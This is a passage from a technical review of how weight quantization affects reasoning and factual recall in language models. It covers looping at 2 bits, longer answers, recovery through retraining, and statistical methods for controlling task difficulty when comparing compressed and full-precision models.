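Lee and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that the harm starts at the tokens the model is most confident about, mainly digits and operators. Compression rarely changes the model's first choice at these points, but it raises the combined probability of all the other tokens. Reasoning models normally sample tokens in proportion to adjusted probabilities, so they occasionally pick a wrong digit.

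A tiny increase in the error rate per token could make a long solution much less likely to be free of errors. If the chance of a wrong digit at each confident token rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the chance that a solution with 10,000 such tokens contains no slip falls from 37% to 5%.

The team first tested this by generating answers with two versions of the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model together, one at full precision and one with 4-bit weights. The full-precision model's confidence determined which version supplied each token. On one AIME problem, with eight attempts per setting, the full-precision model alone was correct six times and the 4-bit model alone three times. When the full-precision model supplied the tokens it was confident about and the 4-bit model supplied the rest, four answers were correct. The reverse arrangement produced one correct answer. Results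 on a single problem are too noisy to draw strong conclusions from.

On AIME 2025, adding random noise to the scores of the 25% most confident tokens caused a large drop in accuracy in every model tested. Adding noise to the 25% least confident tokens caused a much smaller drop. In the examples examined, a corrupted digit or operator always led to a wrong final answer.

The noise continued throughout the answer, so it also affected the tokens in which the model would have corrected its mistakes. The result is therefore weaker evidence against self-correction than it seems. A single wrong digit in otherwise clean text would be a fairer test of recovery.

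Both teams may be right about their own cases. Lotfi's team measured where compression changes the probabilities most, and Lee's team measured which changes do the most harm. Changing a connecting word often leaves the answer the same, but changing a digit usually doesn't. The setups also differed, with Lotfi's team using 3-bit weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and Lee's team using mostly 4-bit formats in a model nine times larger.

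### Two-bit models that never finish

At 2 bits, the reasoning often fails to end. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) compressed the weights of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to 2 bits with GPTQ and let each answer run to 32,000 tokens. They found path-finding failures, in which the model starts repeating itself before it writes any answer, and commitment failures, in which it writes an answer but keeps checking and restating it. The more often a 2-bit model looped on a test, the more accuracy it lost, with a correlation of −0.85 across the pairs of models and tests.

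The team tried two remedies that don't change the weights. In the first, the 16-bit model writes a short plan, and the 2-bit model carries it out. The second, called loop rescue, checks for a run of 20 tokens that appears at least four times within the last 1,024. When the software finds one, it stops the 2-bit model and returns its answer if it has already written one. If it hasn't, the 16-bit model starts the problem again. The table shows accuracy in percent.

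| Model and test | 16 bits | 2 bits | Finished reasoning at 2 bits | 2 bits with plan | 2 bits with loop rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 95.8 | 93.3 | 99.8 | 92.5 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, StrategyQA | 78.9 | 73.4 | 99.9 | 73.2 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, WinoGrande | 88.5 | 77.5 | 98.0 | 78.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 93.0 | 65.0 | 84.2 | 80.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2026 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
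| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 96.1 | 52.7 | 27.1 | 65.7 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 92.4 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 26.4 | 74.2 |

The 16-bit model supplied some of the answers, so Qwen3-8B's jump from 17.2% to 74.2% is less impressive than it looks. On the three worst pairs of model and test, the combined system ran only 9% faster than the 16-bit model alone, so the 16-bit model probably did much of the computation.

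The plans are better evidence about the 2-bit model itself, which still had to carry out every step. On MATH-500, a plan recovered more than half of the accuracy the 32-billion-parameter model had lost. That suggests the model could still do the individual steps but had trouble finding or following an approach. But a plan may also contain the hardest part of the solution, and plans didn't help at all on AIME.

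On WinoGrande and StrategyQA, the larger model finished its reasoning almost every time but still lost 11 and 5.5 points, and neither remedy helped. Unstable generation therefore can't be the only cause of errors at 2 bits. After adjusting for chance, the model kept about the same share of its accuracy on WinoGrande (71%) as on MATH-500 (70%). Alimaskina and colleagues attribute the losses on WinoGrande and StrategyQA to local mistakes with facts, relations or commonsense cues. Lost facts might explain the drop on StrategyQA, but they are unlikely to explain the larger one on WinoGrande, which barely tests factual recall.

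These results come from 2-bit models that still partly worked. The Qwen3-8B that Zheng's team compressed with 2-bit GPTQ failed almost completely, and the internal collapse described earlier looks closer to that failure.

### Do compressed models write more?

Researchers disagree about whether compression makes reasoning longer even when it does no visible harm. Liu and colleagues, in the reference study of compressed reasoning models, found no longer outputs where accuracy held up. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, report that answers often do get longer. They define the inflation on a test as

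inflation = (average length when compressed − average length at full precision) / average length at full precision

and average it over six tests of mathematics, science, coding and mixed reasoning. The table gives some of their results for two Qwen3 reasoning models.

| Model | Version | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 bits, GPTQ | −0.9 | +12% |
| | 4 bits, AWQ | +0.7 | +8% |
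| | 3 bits, GPTQ | −5.4 | +49% |
| | 3 bits, AWQ | −26.8 | +276% |
| Qwen3-30B | 4 bits, GPTQ | −0.2 | +4% |
| | 4 bits, AWQ | −0.7 | +14% |
| | 3 bits, GPTQ | −0.1 | +19% |
| | 3 bits, AWQ | −6.4 | +33% |

The 3-bit GPTQ version of the larger model conflicts most clearly with Liu's finding, because its output was 19% longer even though it lost almost no accuracy.

Several differences in design could explain this disagreement. Lian's team always took the most probable next token, which tends to encourage loops, while Liu's team sampled. Lian's averages also include wrong answers and cover only 100 questions per test, or 30 for AIME, so a few runaway answers can change them a lot. On GSM8K, the 3-bit AWQ version of the larger model averaged 982 tokens instead of 865, and a single looping answer of about 12,000 tokens could account for that difference.

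A short limit on answer length also hides how much longer a compressed model's answers can get. Liu's team stopped answers at 32,768 tokens, but one of Lian's compressed models averaged more than 61,000 on LiveCodeBench. Alimaskina's team tested Qwen3-32B on graduate-level science questions with limits from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. As the limit rose, the original model became more accurate, while the 2-bit model wrote far more for almost no gain in accuracy.

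Runaway answers can't account for all of the added length. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, Lian and colleagues compared the answers one by one and found that most had more reasoning steps in the 3-bit GPTQ model than in the original. But where Alimaskina's 2-bit models lost almost no accuracy, the median answer shrank from 689 to 492 tokens, while a few very long answers raised the average from 861 to 1,027.

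Lotfi's team, which sampled as Liu's did, found that answers stayed close to their original length at 4 bits but grew longer at 3 bits, especially in small models. Across 28 compressed models, larger accuracy losses went with longer answers (a rank correlation of −0.73). Exceptions include the distilled 14-billion-parameter model, which lost five points of accuracy with 3-bit GPTQ while its average answer shrank from 8,500 tokens to 8,300. It seems that lengthening is usually mild at 4 bits and becomes severe when quantization badly damages a model.

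Even slightly longer outputs can cancel the speed gained from quantization. Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds to complete one of Lian's tests at 16 bits and 292 seconds at 4 bits, although the 4-bit version typically generates tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

It is less clear whether the extra text helps. Lotfi's penalty shortened the smallest model's answers by 12% to 23% without lowering average accuracy, so some of the text was unnecessary. Lian's team used a cruder method, telling a 4-bit Qwen3-4B not to restate earlier steps. Its answers to the MBPP tasks got 30% shorter, but accuracy fell from 90% to 81%.

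When Lian's team calibrated the 3-bit GPTQ version on worked mathematics solutions instead of Wikipedia text, its average accuracy rose from 28% to 65% and its answers shrank from 30,000 tokens to 12,000. The extra length therefore seems to be mostly a symptom of quantization damage.

### What retraining recovers

If a short course of training restores a compressed model, the pattern of recovery gives some idea of what compression had damaged. The table shows 2-bit Qwen3-8B before and after OnQ, a method from Zheng's team that trains the compressed model on its own solutions. The "before" model has already been calibrated, with each block of the network adjusted to imitate the original.

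| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Full precision (%) | Share of the gap closed | Unfinished answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.9 | 93.5 | 95.7 | 79% | 1% and 0% |
| MATH-500 | 65.0 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 84% | 24% and 2% |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 15.6 | 44.1 | 71.9 | 51% | 70% and 23% |
| LiveCodeBench | 18.8 | 55.0 | 73.6 | 66% | 55% and 6% |
| MMLU-Redux | 69.7 | 78.8 | 87.4 | 51% | 5% and 0% |
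| GPQA-Diamond | 27.8 | 43.4 | 59.9 | 49% | 19% and 0% |

Scores rise by the most points on LiveCodeBench and AIME, the tests with the longest answers. As a share of the gap closed, though, AIME's recovery is no better than that of the two knowledge-heavy tests. Adjusting for chance doesn't change that share, since it rescales all three scores in the same way.

Much of what OnQ repairs is unstable generation. The calibrated 2-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B repeated itself more as its answers went on. Repeated tokens made up 6.7% of the first 4,000 tokens and 21.1% of those beyond 8,000. After 100 training steps, they made up only about 1% at any point in the answer. On MATH-500, versions trained with earlier methods got stuck repeating themselves and answered wrongly on 11% to 54% of questions, compared with 2.4% for OnQ and none for the original model.

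Training on the model's own text is an important part of the repair. Zheng and colleagues trained the same calibrated 1.7-billion-parameter model on ready-made solutions instead, with the same objective and amount of training, and it reached 61.0% on MATH-500, against 69.4% with its own text. Ready-made solutions contain none of the model's own mistakes, so they give it no practice in continuing after one. The gap fits the view that compression damages recovery from mistakes as well as the individual steps.

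It is harder to tell whether the model lost facts. On MMLU-Redux, accuracy rose by 9 points while unfinished answers fell by less than 5, so at least half of the gain came from better answers. The model may have relearned some facts from the original model during training, but a smaller experiment makes that less likely to be the full explanation. When the team trained a 2-bit Qwen3-1.7B only on mathematics problems, its MMLU-Redux score still rose from 45.1% to 49.6%. Some of that gain may come from the test's mathematics questions, but training on mathematics is unlikely to restore facts about law or history. Some of the knowledge was probably still in the weights, and the model had trouble using it. The remaining half of the gap could be due to lost facts, lost skill or both.

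ReQAT, from Lee's team, first trains the full-precision model on ready-made mathematical solutions, then trains the 4-bit version on some of the same solutions. The table shows the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with everything at 4 bits.

| Test | 4 bits, no training (%) | ReQAT (%) | Full precision, no training (%) | Full precision, trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 50.1 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 64.8 |
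| LiveCodeBench | 48.0 | 53.6 | 51.7 | 53.7 |
| MMLU | 72.1 | 73.1 | 75.0 | 74.8 |

ReQAT closed the whole gap to the trained full-precision model on both LiveCodeBench and AIME. The modest 5.6-point gain on LiveCodeBench came from mathematics practice alone, so the 4-bit model can't have lost its programming skill. On MMLU, ReQAT recovered one of the nearly three points lost to compression. That is consistent with a small loss of facts that mathematics practice can't restore, though the differences are slight.

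The recovery was also incomplete in the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model. ReQAT raised its 4-bit AIME score from 23.1% to 41.9%, but the trained full-precision version scored 48.8%.

The results only partly support the idea that slips at confident tokens cause the harm. At the largest training budget, repeating the same solutions, which the team expected to strengthen those tokens, raised AIME accuracy by about five points over using new ones. Adding a component that directly rewards confidence had mixed effects, and the best AIME score with everything at 4 bits came from a version of ReQAT without it.

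Retraining changes the weights, so a model that recovers may have relearned what compression removed. Remedies that work without changing the weights give better evidence that an ability survived. If a 3-bit model's chain of thought contains the right answer, or a 2-bit model can solve a problem from an outline, some of the skill must remain. These remedies helped most when models looped or abandoned right answers, and least when orderly reasoning contained mistakes or the problems were hardest.

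Some developers now train with 4-bit weights before release, as OpenAI did for its GPT-OSS models and Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2 Thinking. Both companies say their published benchmark scores are for the 4-bit versions. Those scores are high, so a model can reason well with 4-bit weights, at least when its training takes the rounding into account. To measure the format's effect on those scores, the companies would have to give a 16-bit version the same final training and compare the two.

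## How to control for task difficulty

How much accuracy a quantized model loses on a test depends partly on how hard the test was for the original model. If the original passes nearly every question easily, some rounding error can occur without changing many answers. Accuracy also can't fall much if the original already fails nearly every question. A fair comparison of recall with reasoning therefore needs questions that are equally hard for the original model, which published comparisons rarely have.

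### What counts as difficult

"Difficult" can mean that the full-precision model often fails, that the solution takes many steps, that the output is long, or that the fact is rare. These don't always go together. Naming an obscure politician's birthplace takes one step and two words, but a model may almost never get it right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra et al., 2024) found that Llama-2-70B answered 82% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 55% of GSM8K's school problems, although most people would find the trivia harder.

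Only the full-precision success rate puts recall and reasoning on one scale. It also has the closest link to how rounding causes errors. When a model chooses between two answers, its margin is the lead of the higher-scoring one. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats rounding as random noise added to that margin:

chance of a changed decision = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where m is the original margin, σ is the typical size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of half σ changes 31% of the time, and one with a margin of two σ changes 2% of the time. The formula fitted reward models, which judge which of two answers is better. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 89% to 100% of the changed decisions had margins below two σ.

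A model that often fails probably has many thin margins, so its failure rate should predict how much compression hurts it. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found this in agents that call software tools. The compressed agents mostly repeated mistakes the original agents already made occasionally, and only 0.18% of their failures were new.

Prompts don't always rank in the same order of difficulty at different precisions. *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models* (2026) measured how often a small model succeeded on each prompt. On the 21 hardest prompts, the difficulty rankings for the 16-bit and 8-bit versions were similar (a rank correlation of 0.84), but those for the 16-bit and 4-bit versions were only weakly correlated (0.40). With so few prompts, some of that mismatch could be chance.

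Matching recall and reasoning questions on length or number of steps as well would be a mistake. If reasoning suffers more because errors add up over many steps, this matching would remove the effect the comparison is meant to detect.

### Hard tasks do not always lose the most

In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether quantization lowers scores more on harder tasks. They ran 12 chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters on 13 datasets, using 4-bit and 8-bit formats and always taking the most probable next token. Hard tasks did not consistently lose the most. MMLU scores barely changed in most models under 4-bit AWQ, while scores on ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, sometimes fell by more than three points.

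However, they classified tasks by reputation. Their hard tasks were those "widely considered challenging", such as GSM8K, MMLU and the hardest MATH problems (level 5). At full precision, Llama-3.1-70B scored 88.7% on GSM8K and 82.3% on MMLU, but only 69.5% on ARC-Challenge, so two of the supposedly hard tasks were easier for that model than ARC-Challenge.

The quantization method also affected some results far more than difficulty did. With 8-bit SmoothQuant, the 405-billion-parameter Llama fell from 60.0% to 18.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only from 37.1% to 35.0% on level-5 mathematics. The researchers suggest that SmoothQuant wasn't designed for models of that size.

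Lee, Park and colleagues conclude that quantization magnifies a model's existing weaknesses. That is close to saying that quantization does more harm on tasks where the model already has a low success rate, so their result is mainly a reason not to define difficulty by which tasks are reputed to be hard.

### How uniform damage can look uneven

Suppose compression does exactly the same damage to every task. One way to define "the same" is by log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

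log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The table shows what happens if all questions in a test are equally hard and compression lowers the log-odds of success on each one by 0.5.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Share retained | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 3 | 97% | 60% |
| 80% | 71% | 9 | 89% | 46% |
| 50% | 38% | 12 | 76% | 24% |
| 20% | 13% | 7 | 66% | 9% |
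| 10% | 6% | 4 | 63% | 4% |

The same damage to a model produces three different rankings of the tests, depending on the metric. The medium-difficulty test loses the most accuracy points, the hardest test keeps the smallest share of its original accuracy, and the easiest test has the largest proportional increase in wrong answers.

Quantization can also damage two tasks unequally while lowering their accuracy by the same amount. If reasoning accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and recall accuracy from 50% to 40%, both lose ten points, but reasoning loses 0.81 in log-odds and recall only 0.41.

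A log-odds loss of 0.5 is realistic for heavy compression. *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models for Code Generation on Low-Resource Language Benchmarks* (2024) modeled the log-odds of success for five coding models on Lua programming tasks. Going from 2 to 4 bits raised the log-odds by 0.668, and going from 4 to 8 bits by only 0.094. Bit width explained little of the overall variation in success.

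The same calculation changes how Lee and Park's results look. The table compares GSM8K with level-5 mathematics, using their scores for 4-bit AWQ.

| Model | GSM8K, 16 → 4 bits (%) | Points lost | Log-odds lost | MATH level 5, 16 → 4 bits (%) | Points lost | Log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 → 18.0 | 15.4 | 0.83 | 4.2 → 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.5 → 61.4 | 3.1 | 0.13 | 11.2 → 8.3 | 2.9 | 0.33 |
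| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7 → 73.4 | 3.3 | 0.17 | 11.7 → 10.0 | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.7 → 90.8 | −2.1 | −0.23 | 28.7 → 27.9 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.8 → 88.2 | 2.7 | 0.28 | 31.0 → 29.4 | 1.5 | 0.07 |

The smallest model lost six times as many points on GSM8K as on the harder test, but its loss in log-odds was slightly larger on the harder test. The 8-billion-parameter model lost twice as many points on GSM8K, but its loss in log-odds was the same on both tests. One 70-billion-parameter model improved on GSM8K and the other got worse, which suggests that changes of two or three points there are mostly noise.

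The smallest model also allows a rough comparison of arithmetic with knowledge. Its GSM8K score fell from 0.33 to 0.18, and its MMLU score fell from 45.4% to 40.5%, or from 0.27 to 0.21 after adjusting for chance. GSM8K kept 54% of its accuracy, while MMLU kept 76% of its adjusted score. The starting scores are too close to explain that gap, but the answer format could explain some of it, since MMLU only requires choosing a letter.

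Measuring losses in log-odds is a convention, and other scales give different answers. The formula that Zhou and colleagues fitted in 2026 implies that compression that lowers a 50% score to 38% would lower a 10% score to 4%, compared with 6% on the log-odds scale. The two scales nearly agree for easy tests but diverge for hard ones. Choosing recall and reasoning questions with the same success rate before compression is safer than correcting the scores afterwards, because any sensible scale then gives the same ranking.

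To control for difficulty, researchers need the model's success rate on each question, because two tests with the same average score can respond differently to quantization. For example, a model might have a 55% chance of answering each question correctly on one test, while on another it always gets the same 55% of questions right and the rest wrong. Lowering the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5 on every question would reduce the first score to 43% but barely change the second. Factual recall may be closer to the second case, because a model often either knows a fact or doesn't.

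### Guessing and small tests

Correcting for guessing can make the measured loss from quantization much larger. In UniComp, 4-bit GPTQ lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GPQA score from 33.33% to 28.28%, so the model kept 85% of its raw accuracy. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the score above chance fell from 8.33 points to 3.28, and the model kept only 39% of that margin.

The raw measure is even more misleading for pruned models. After Wanda pruned half its weights, Llama scored 23.3% on GPQA, which is below chance, yet this counts as retaining 70% of its original score. Von Rad and colleagues attribute GPQA's apparent robustness to its multiple-choice format, which is consistent with these numbers. If the pruned model's GPQA result counted as zero, its overall reasoning score would fall from 40% to 17%. The same chance correction lowers the GPTQ version's reasoning score from 81% to 66%, while its scores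 on MMLU and ARC-Challenge stay near 100%. Correcting for chance makes the gap between knowledge and reasoning in UniComp look larger.

But the GPQA drop is only ten questions out of 198, from 66 right answers to 56. The standard error of a score, which measures how much it would vary with a different sample of questions, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of questions. For GPQA this is about 3.3 points for each score, or 4.6 points for the difference between them if one treats the two scores as independent. The drop of five points is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The interval around the 39% figure runs from below zero to above 100%.

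AIME also has too few problems to measure small losses reliably. At 45% accuracy on 120 problems, the standard error is about 4.5 points. The distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 1.7 points at 4 bits, which is only two problems and could easily be chance. Its 15-point loss at 3 bits is more convincing, at about 2.4 standard errors of the difference.

Even larger tests can rank formats misleadingly. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), GSM8K scores for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 75.66% to 79.08% among several 5-bit formats, and some of them beat the 16-bit original. The paper attributes this to the structure of the errors in each format. But with 1,319 questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a 3.4-point gap between the best and worst of several formats would not be surprising by chance alone.

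Some researchers drop very hard tests because their ratios are unstable. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtic, Marques and colleagues, 2024) examines losses on individual harder tests only where the full-precision model scored above 40%. This avoids dividing by very small numbers, but it also excludes the tests on which thin margins are probably most common.

*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, kept the hard tests and defined difficulty by full-precision accuracy. Scores barely changed on tests where that accuracy was above 90%, while the hardest tests showed both the largest relative gains and the steepest losses. Part of that spread is expected, because dividing by a small starting score makes relative changes larger.

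### Answers that flip in both directions

Average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many individual answers change. Dutta and colleagues introduced a measure called flips, the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. With 4-bit GPTQ, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model lost 0.58 points on MMLU, but 8.26% of its answers flipped. About 4.4% of all answers went from right to wrong and 3.8% from wrong to right.

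Compression changed about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, even though each question has three wrong options and only one right one. This is because the model's wrong answers had thinner margins. Its chosen option led by an average of 0.72 in probability when it was right and 0.49 when it was wrong. Compression changed 9.3% of its right answers and 15.3% of its wrong ones. Nearly half of the changed wrong answers became correct, more than the third expected by chance, presumably because the correct option was often the runner-up.

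Flips and accuracy can lead to very different conclusions about recall and reasoning. The table shows results for the base Llama-2-70B, quantized to 4 bits with bitsandbytes.

| Test | 16 bits (%) | 4 bits (%) | Points lost | Log-odds lost | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 82.2 | 81.0 | 1.2 | 0.08 | 4.3% |
| GSM8K | 54.6 | 52.5 | 2.1 | 0.09 | 18.5% |

Four times as many answers flipped on the reasoning test as on TriviaQA, but the loss in log-odds was almost the same. Dutta and colleagues attribute the difference in flips to TriviaQA being easier. Solution length probably also matters, because one changed token early in a worked solution can change the rest. The result covers only one model, whose chat version gained 0.9 points on GSM8K and lost 1.3 on TriviaQA.

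A paired test makes use of the fact that both versions answered the same questions. McNemar's test ignores every question on which the versions agree and compares the other two groups:

z = (lost − gained) / √(lost + gained)

A z value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be due to chance. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested 4-bit copies of two Cloudflare models that choose from fixed options, using 31,275 questions. The 27-billion-parameter copy got 436 questions wrong that the original got right, and 430 right that the original got wrong, so z is 0.2 and the accuracy change is indistinguishable from zero. For the 9-billion-parameter copy, the counts were 527 and 413, so z is 3.7 and the loss is real, though only 0.4 points.

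The same test could show whether Llama's ten-question drop on GPQA is real. If compression changed 26 answers or fewer between right and wrong (say, 18 lost and 8 gained), the drop would reach the usual significance threshold. If it changed 50, the drop could easily be due to chance. The two accuracy scores would be the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to tell whether the drop is real.

### The selection trap

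Studies often take the questions the full-precision model got right and check how many the compressed copy still gets right. When answers are sampled randomly, the full-precision model would also get some of these questions wrong if it were run again.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the model passes half of them 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. One run gives about 600 right answers. If the same model tries those 600 questions again, it gets about 450 right. A compressed model tested only on those 600 questions would therefore appear to lose 25% even if it were an exact copy of the original. Most of that loss comes from questions the original passed by luck the first time.

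Testing a quantized model only on questions the original model answered correctly can bias a comparison between recall and reasoning. Recall tests often take the model's most probable answer, so the original nearly always gives the same answer when retested. Reasoning models usually sample their answers, so the original often fails a question it passed earlier. Selecting questions this way would make reasoning look more fragile even if quantization had no effect.

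Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but the design still counts only correct answers that become wrong after quantization, as in the ParaRel experiment. The answer changes on MMLU suggest that wrong answers that become correct can nearly offset these losses.

The solution is to choose questions with one set of runs and measure the starting accuracy with another. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, did this when comparing successive GPT models. They first ran a few questions from each of eleven benchmarks to find ones that the models passed only some of the time, and they left those runs out of the main analysis. They then ran 900 questions 50 times on each model. As a control, they shuffled the model labels on the answers and repeated the whole analysis 1,000 times, and it almost never detected a change.

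Most published comparisons use one run per question. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive versions of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and found that single runs missed 42% of the questions on which the success rate had reliably changed. Xu and Wu report that single runs in that study also flagged 25% of unchanged questions as changed.

### What exam statistics can add

Exam designers have a similar problem when they compare students who took different questions. They often use item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies several versions of it to language models. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a right answer are

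log-odds = θ − b

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Lowering the log-odds by 0.5 everywhere is the same as reducing θ by 0.5, so the Rasch model gives a precise meaning to uniform damage.

A fuller version adds two terms:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ converts log-odds back into a probability, and c is the chance that a very weak model gets the question right, roughly 0.25 for four options. The term a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 2, a loss of 0.5 in ability lowers the log-odds by 1. If reasoning questions separate models more sharply than recall questions do, the same loss of general ability would reduce reasoning scores more, even if compression doesn't specifically impair reasoning.

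Exam designers check whether a question is harder for one group than for equally able people in another, which they call differential item functioning. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) describes several tests for it, including a form of logistic regression. Researchers could treat original and quantized models as the two groups and use these tests to check whether quantized models do worse on reasoning questions than their overall ability predicts.

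As of late 2026, nobody seems to have applied item response theory to compressed models. One obstacle is that estimating difficulty this way requires results from many models, and an original and its compressed copy provide only two sets. The 76 compressed versions that Zhou and colleagues tested, along with their ten originals, would be a better start.

With a single ability score per model, compression could also only make every question harder or every question easier, so the score couldn't represent flips in both directions. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this constraint by placing models and questions in a shared space, where a model does better on questions near it.

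### Building a fair comparison

The first step is to collect a large pool of closed-book recall questions and multi-step problems and run the full-precision model on each many times. *Beyond the Mean* recommends at least three runs for comparing versions, but that is too few for matching questions by difficulty. For a question with a true success rate of 50%, the estimated rate would have a standard error of 29 points with three runs, 11 with 20, and 7 with 50. For both recall and reasoning, the runs should vary the wording as well as the random seed, since a model that knows a fact under one wording may miss it under another.

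Researchers can then pair recall and reasoning questions with similar success rates, for example by taking equal numbers from each ten-point band. They should discard the runs used for matching and measure both sets again, because the selection trap also affects matched sets. Suppose recall questions have an average success rate of 30% and reasoning questions 70%, with rates varying widely within each set. If researchers keep the questions that passed exactly five of ten runs, new runs of the same model would give about 47% on recall and 53% on reasoning, because each set moves back towards its own average. (This assumes that the rates follow beta distributions with parameters adding up to 2.) Keeping questions that passed 25 of 50 runs instead reduces the gap to less than two points.

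Both question sets need the same answer format, ideally a short free-form answer, which is hard to guess. The marking also has to accept harmless changes in style, because a compressed model that starts writing "the city of Florence" instead of "Florence" hasn't forgotten the answer. On an instruction-following test, Xu and Wu found that the newest GPT model scored 3.9 points below its predecessor under strict marking, but 0.04 points below when the marking ignored surface formatting.

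The original and quantized models should have the same limit on answer length, and it should be high enough that the original rarely reaches it. Quantized reasoning models sometimes write much longer answers, so a tight limit penalizes them for length as well as for mistakes. Researchers should record unfinished answers separately from wrong ones, to show whether the model lacked the answer or failed to stop.

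The compression itself also needs repeating. Calibrating GPTQ on mathematics instead of Wikipedia raised one 3-bit model's GSM8K score by 18 points, so a single calibration set could decide the result. Compressing the model several times, each with a different sample of neutral text, would show how much the rounding varies. Rerunning one compressed model with different random seeds wouldn't show this, because every run shares the same rounding errors.

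The full-precision model should then go through the whole procedure again as a control. On the same 2,400 questions, Blagojevich and Sunderland found that restarting the server, changing the batch size or switching software changed 0% to 0.92% of answers. Quantization changed 0.9% to 2.1% at 8 bits and 3.5% to 5.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit changes clearly exceed this noise, but in one case quantizing to 8 bits changed only 21 answers, while restarting a 4-bit model changed 20.

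Their models give each answer in one pass, and the noise is probably much larger for long written reasoning. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite work by Patodiya in which repeated runs of the same agent diverged in 37.4% of episodes at 16 bits and 82.5% at 4 bits when the software reused earlier computations. Since the noise can grow with compression, researchers should rerun the compressed model too.

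### Testing whether the losses differ

The usual mistake at this stage is to test recall and reasoning separately, find a significant loss in one and no significant loss in the other, and conclude that they differ. The two losses may be nearly the same size, with one just over the threshold. The comparison needs a test of the interaction, meaning whether the effect of compression depends on the type of task:

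log-odds of a right answer = question effect + a × compressed + d × (compressed × reasoning)

"Compressed" is 1 for the compressed model and 0 for the original, and "reasoning" is 1 for reasoning questions and 0 for recall. The question effect accounts for each question's difficulty, a is the effect of compression on recall, and d is the extra effect on reasoning. A negative d means compression hurts reasoning more than recall. If recall falls from 60% to 50% and reasoning from 60% to 45%, a is −0.41 and d is −0.20. In a real analysis, the equation should also let the effect of compression vary between questions and calibration sets, so that repeated runs don't count as independent evidence.

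Suppose the recall and reasoning sets both start at 50% accuracy, compression lowers recall by 0.5 in log-odds and reasoning by 0.8, and 30% of the questions in each set change between right and wrong. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between these two declines would require roughly 900 questions of each type, so AIME's 120 problems are too few on their own.

*Compress and Forget* (2026) used parts of this design to test whether 4-bit quantization makes models more prone to proactive interference, where earlier information gets in the way of remembering newer information. It varied the amount of interference over eight levels and fitted an interaction between compression and interference, with separate effects for model, random seed and type of information. As interference increased, the 4-bit model's disadvantage grew when the answers were words but shrank slightly when they were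 numbers. The effect of difficulty therefore depended on the type of content, so a correction for difficulty estimated on one task may not carry over to another.

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) also fitted interactions between quantization and task and between quantization and text length, using texts of 8,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. It used RULER, a test in which the model must find information in a long prompt, so the comparison did not include recall from the weights. Such estimates can be unstable. When the Lua study's researchers added every pairwise interaction to their equation, only one interaction was significant and none of the main effects were.

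### Separating recall from reasoning

Even a well-matched comparison uses different questions for the two skills. A better test changes one skill's contribution while keeping the question the same.

One way to control for task difficulty is to ask the same question with and without the relevant facts in the prompt. For example, a model can answer "Was the composer of this opera born before the architect of that bridge?" from memory or with both birth dates supplied. If quantization damages only recall, the loss in accuracy should disappear when the prompt contains the dates. Any loss that remains must come from reading or reasoning.

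Supplying facts also makes the question easier, though, so the two conditions again differ in difficulty. Suppose the full-precision model scores 60% from memory and 90% with the facts, and the compressed model scores 45% and 88%. In log-odds, the loss from compression drops from 0.61 to 0.20, so about a third of it remains, even though the drop from 15 percentage points to 2 suggests that recall caused nearly all of it. Researchers could add more comparisons to the questions with supplied facts until the full-precision model scores 60% again. The same caution applies to Sathyanarayanan and Xu's comparison of closed-book questions with reading comprehension.

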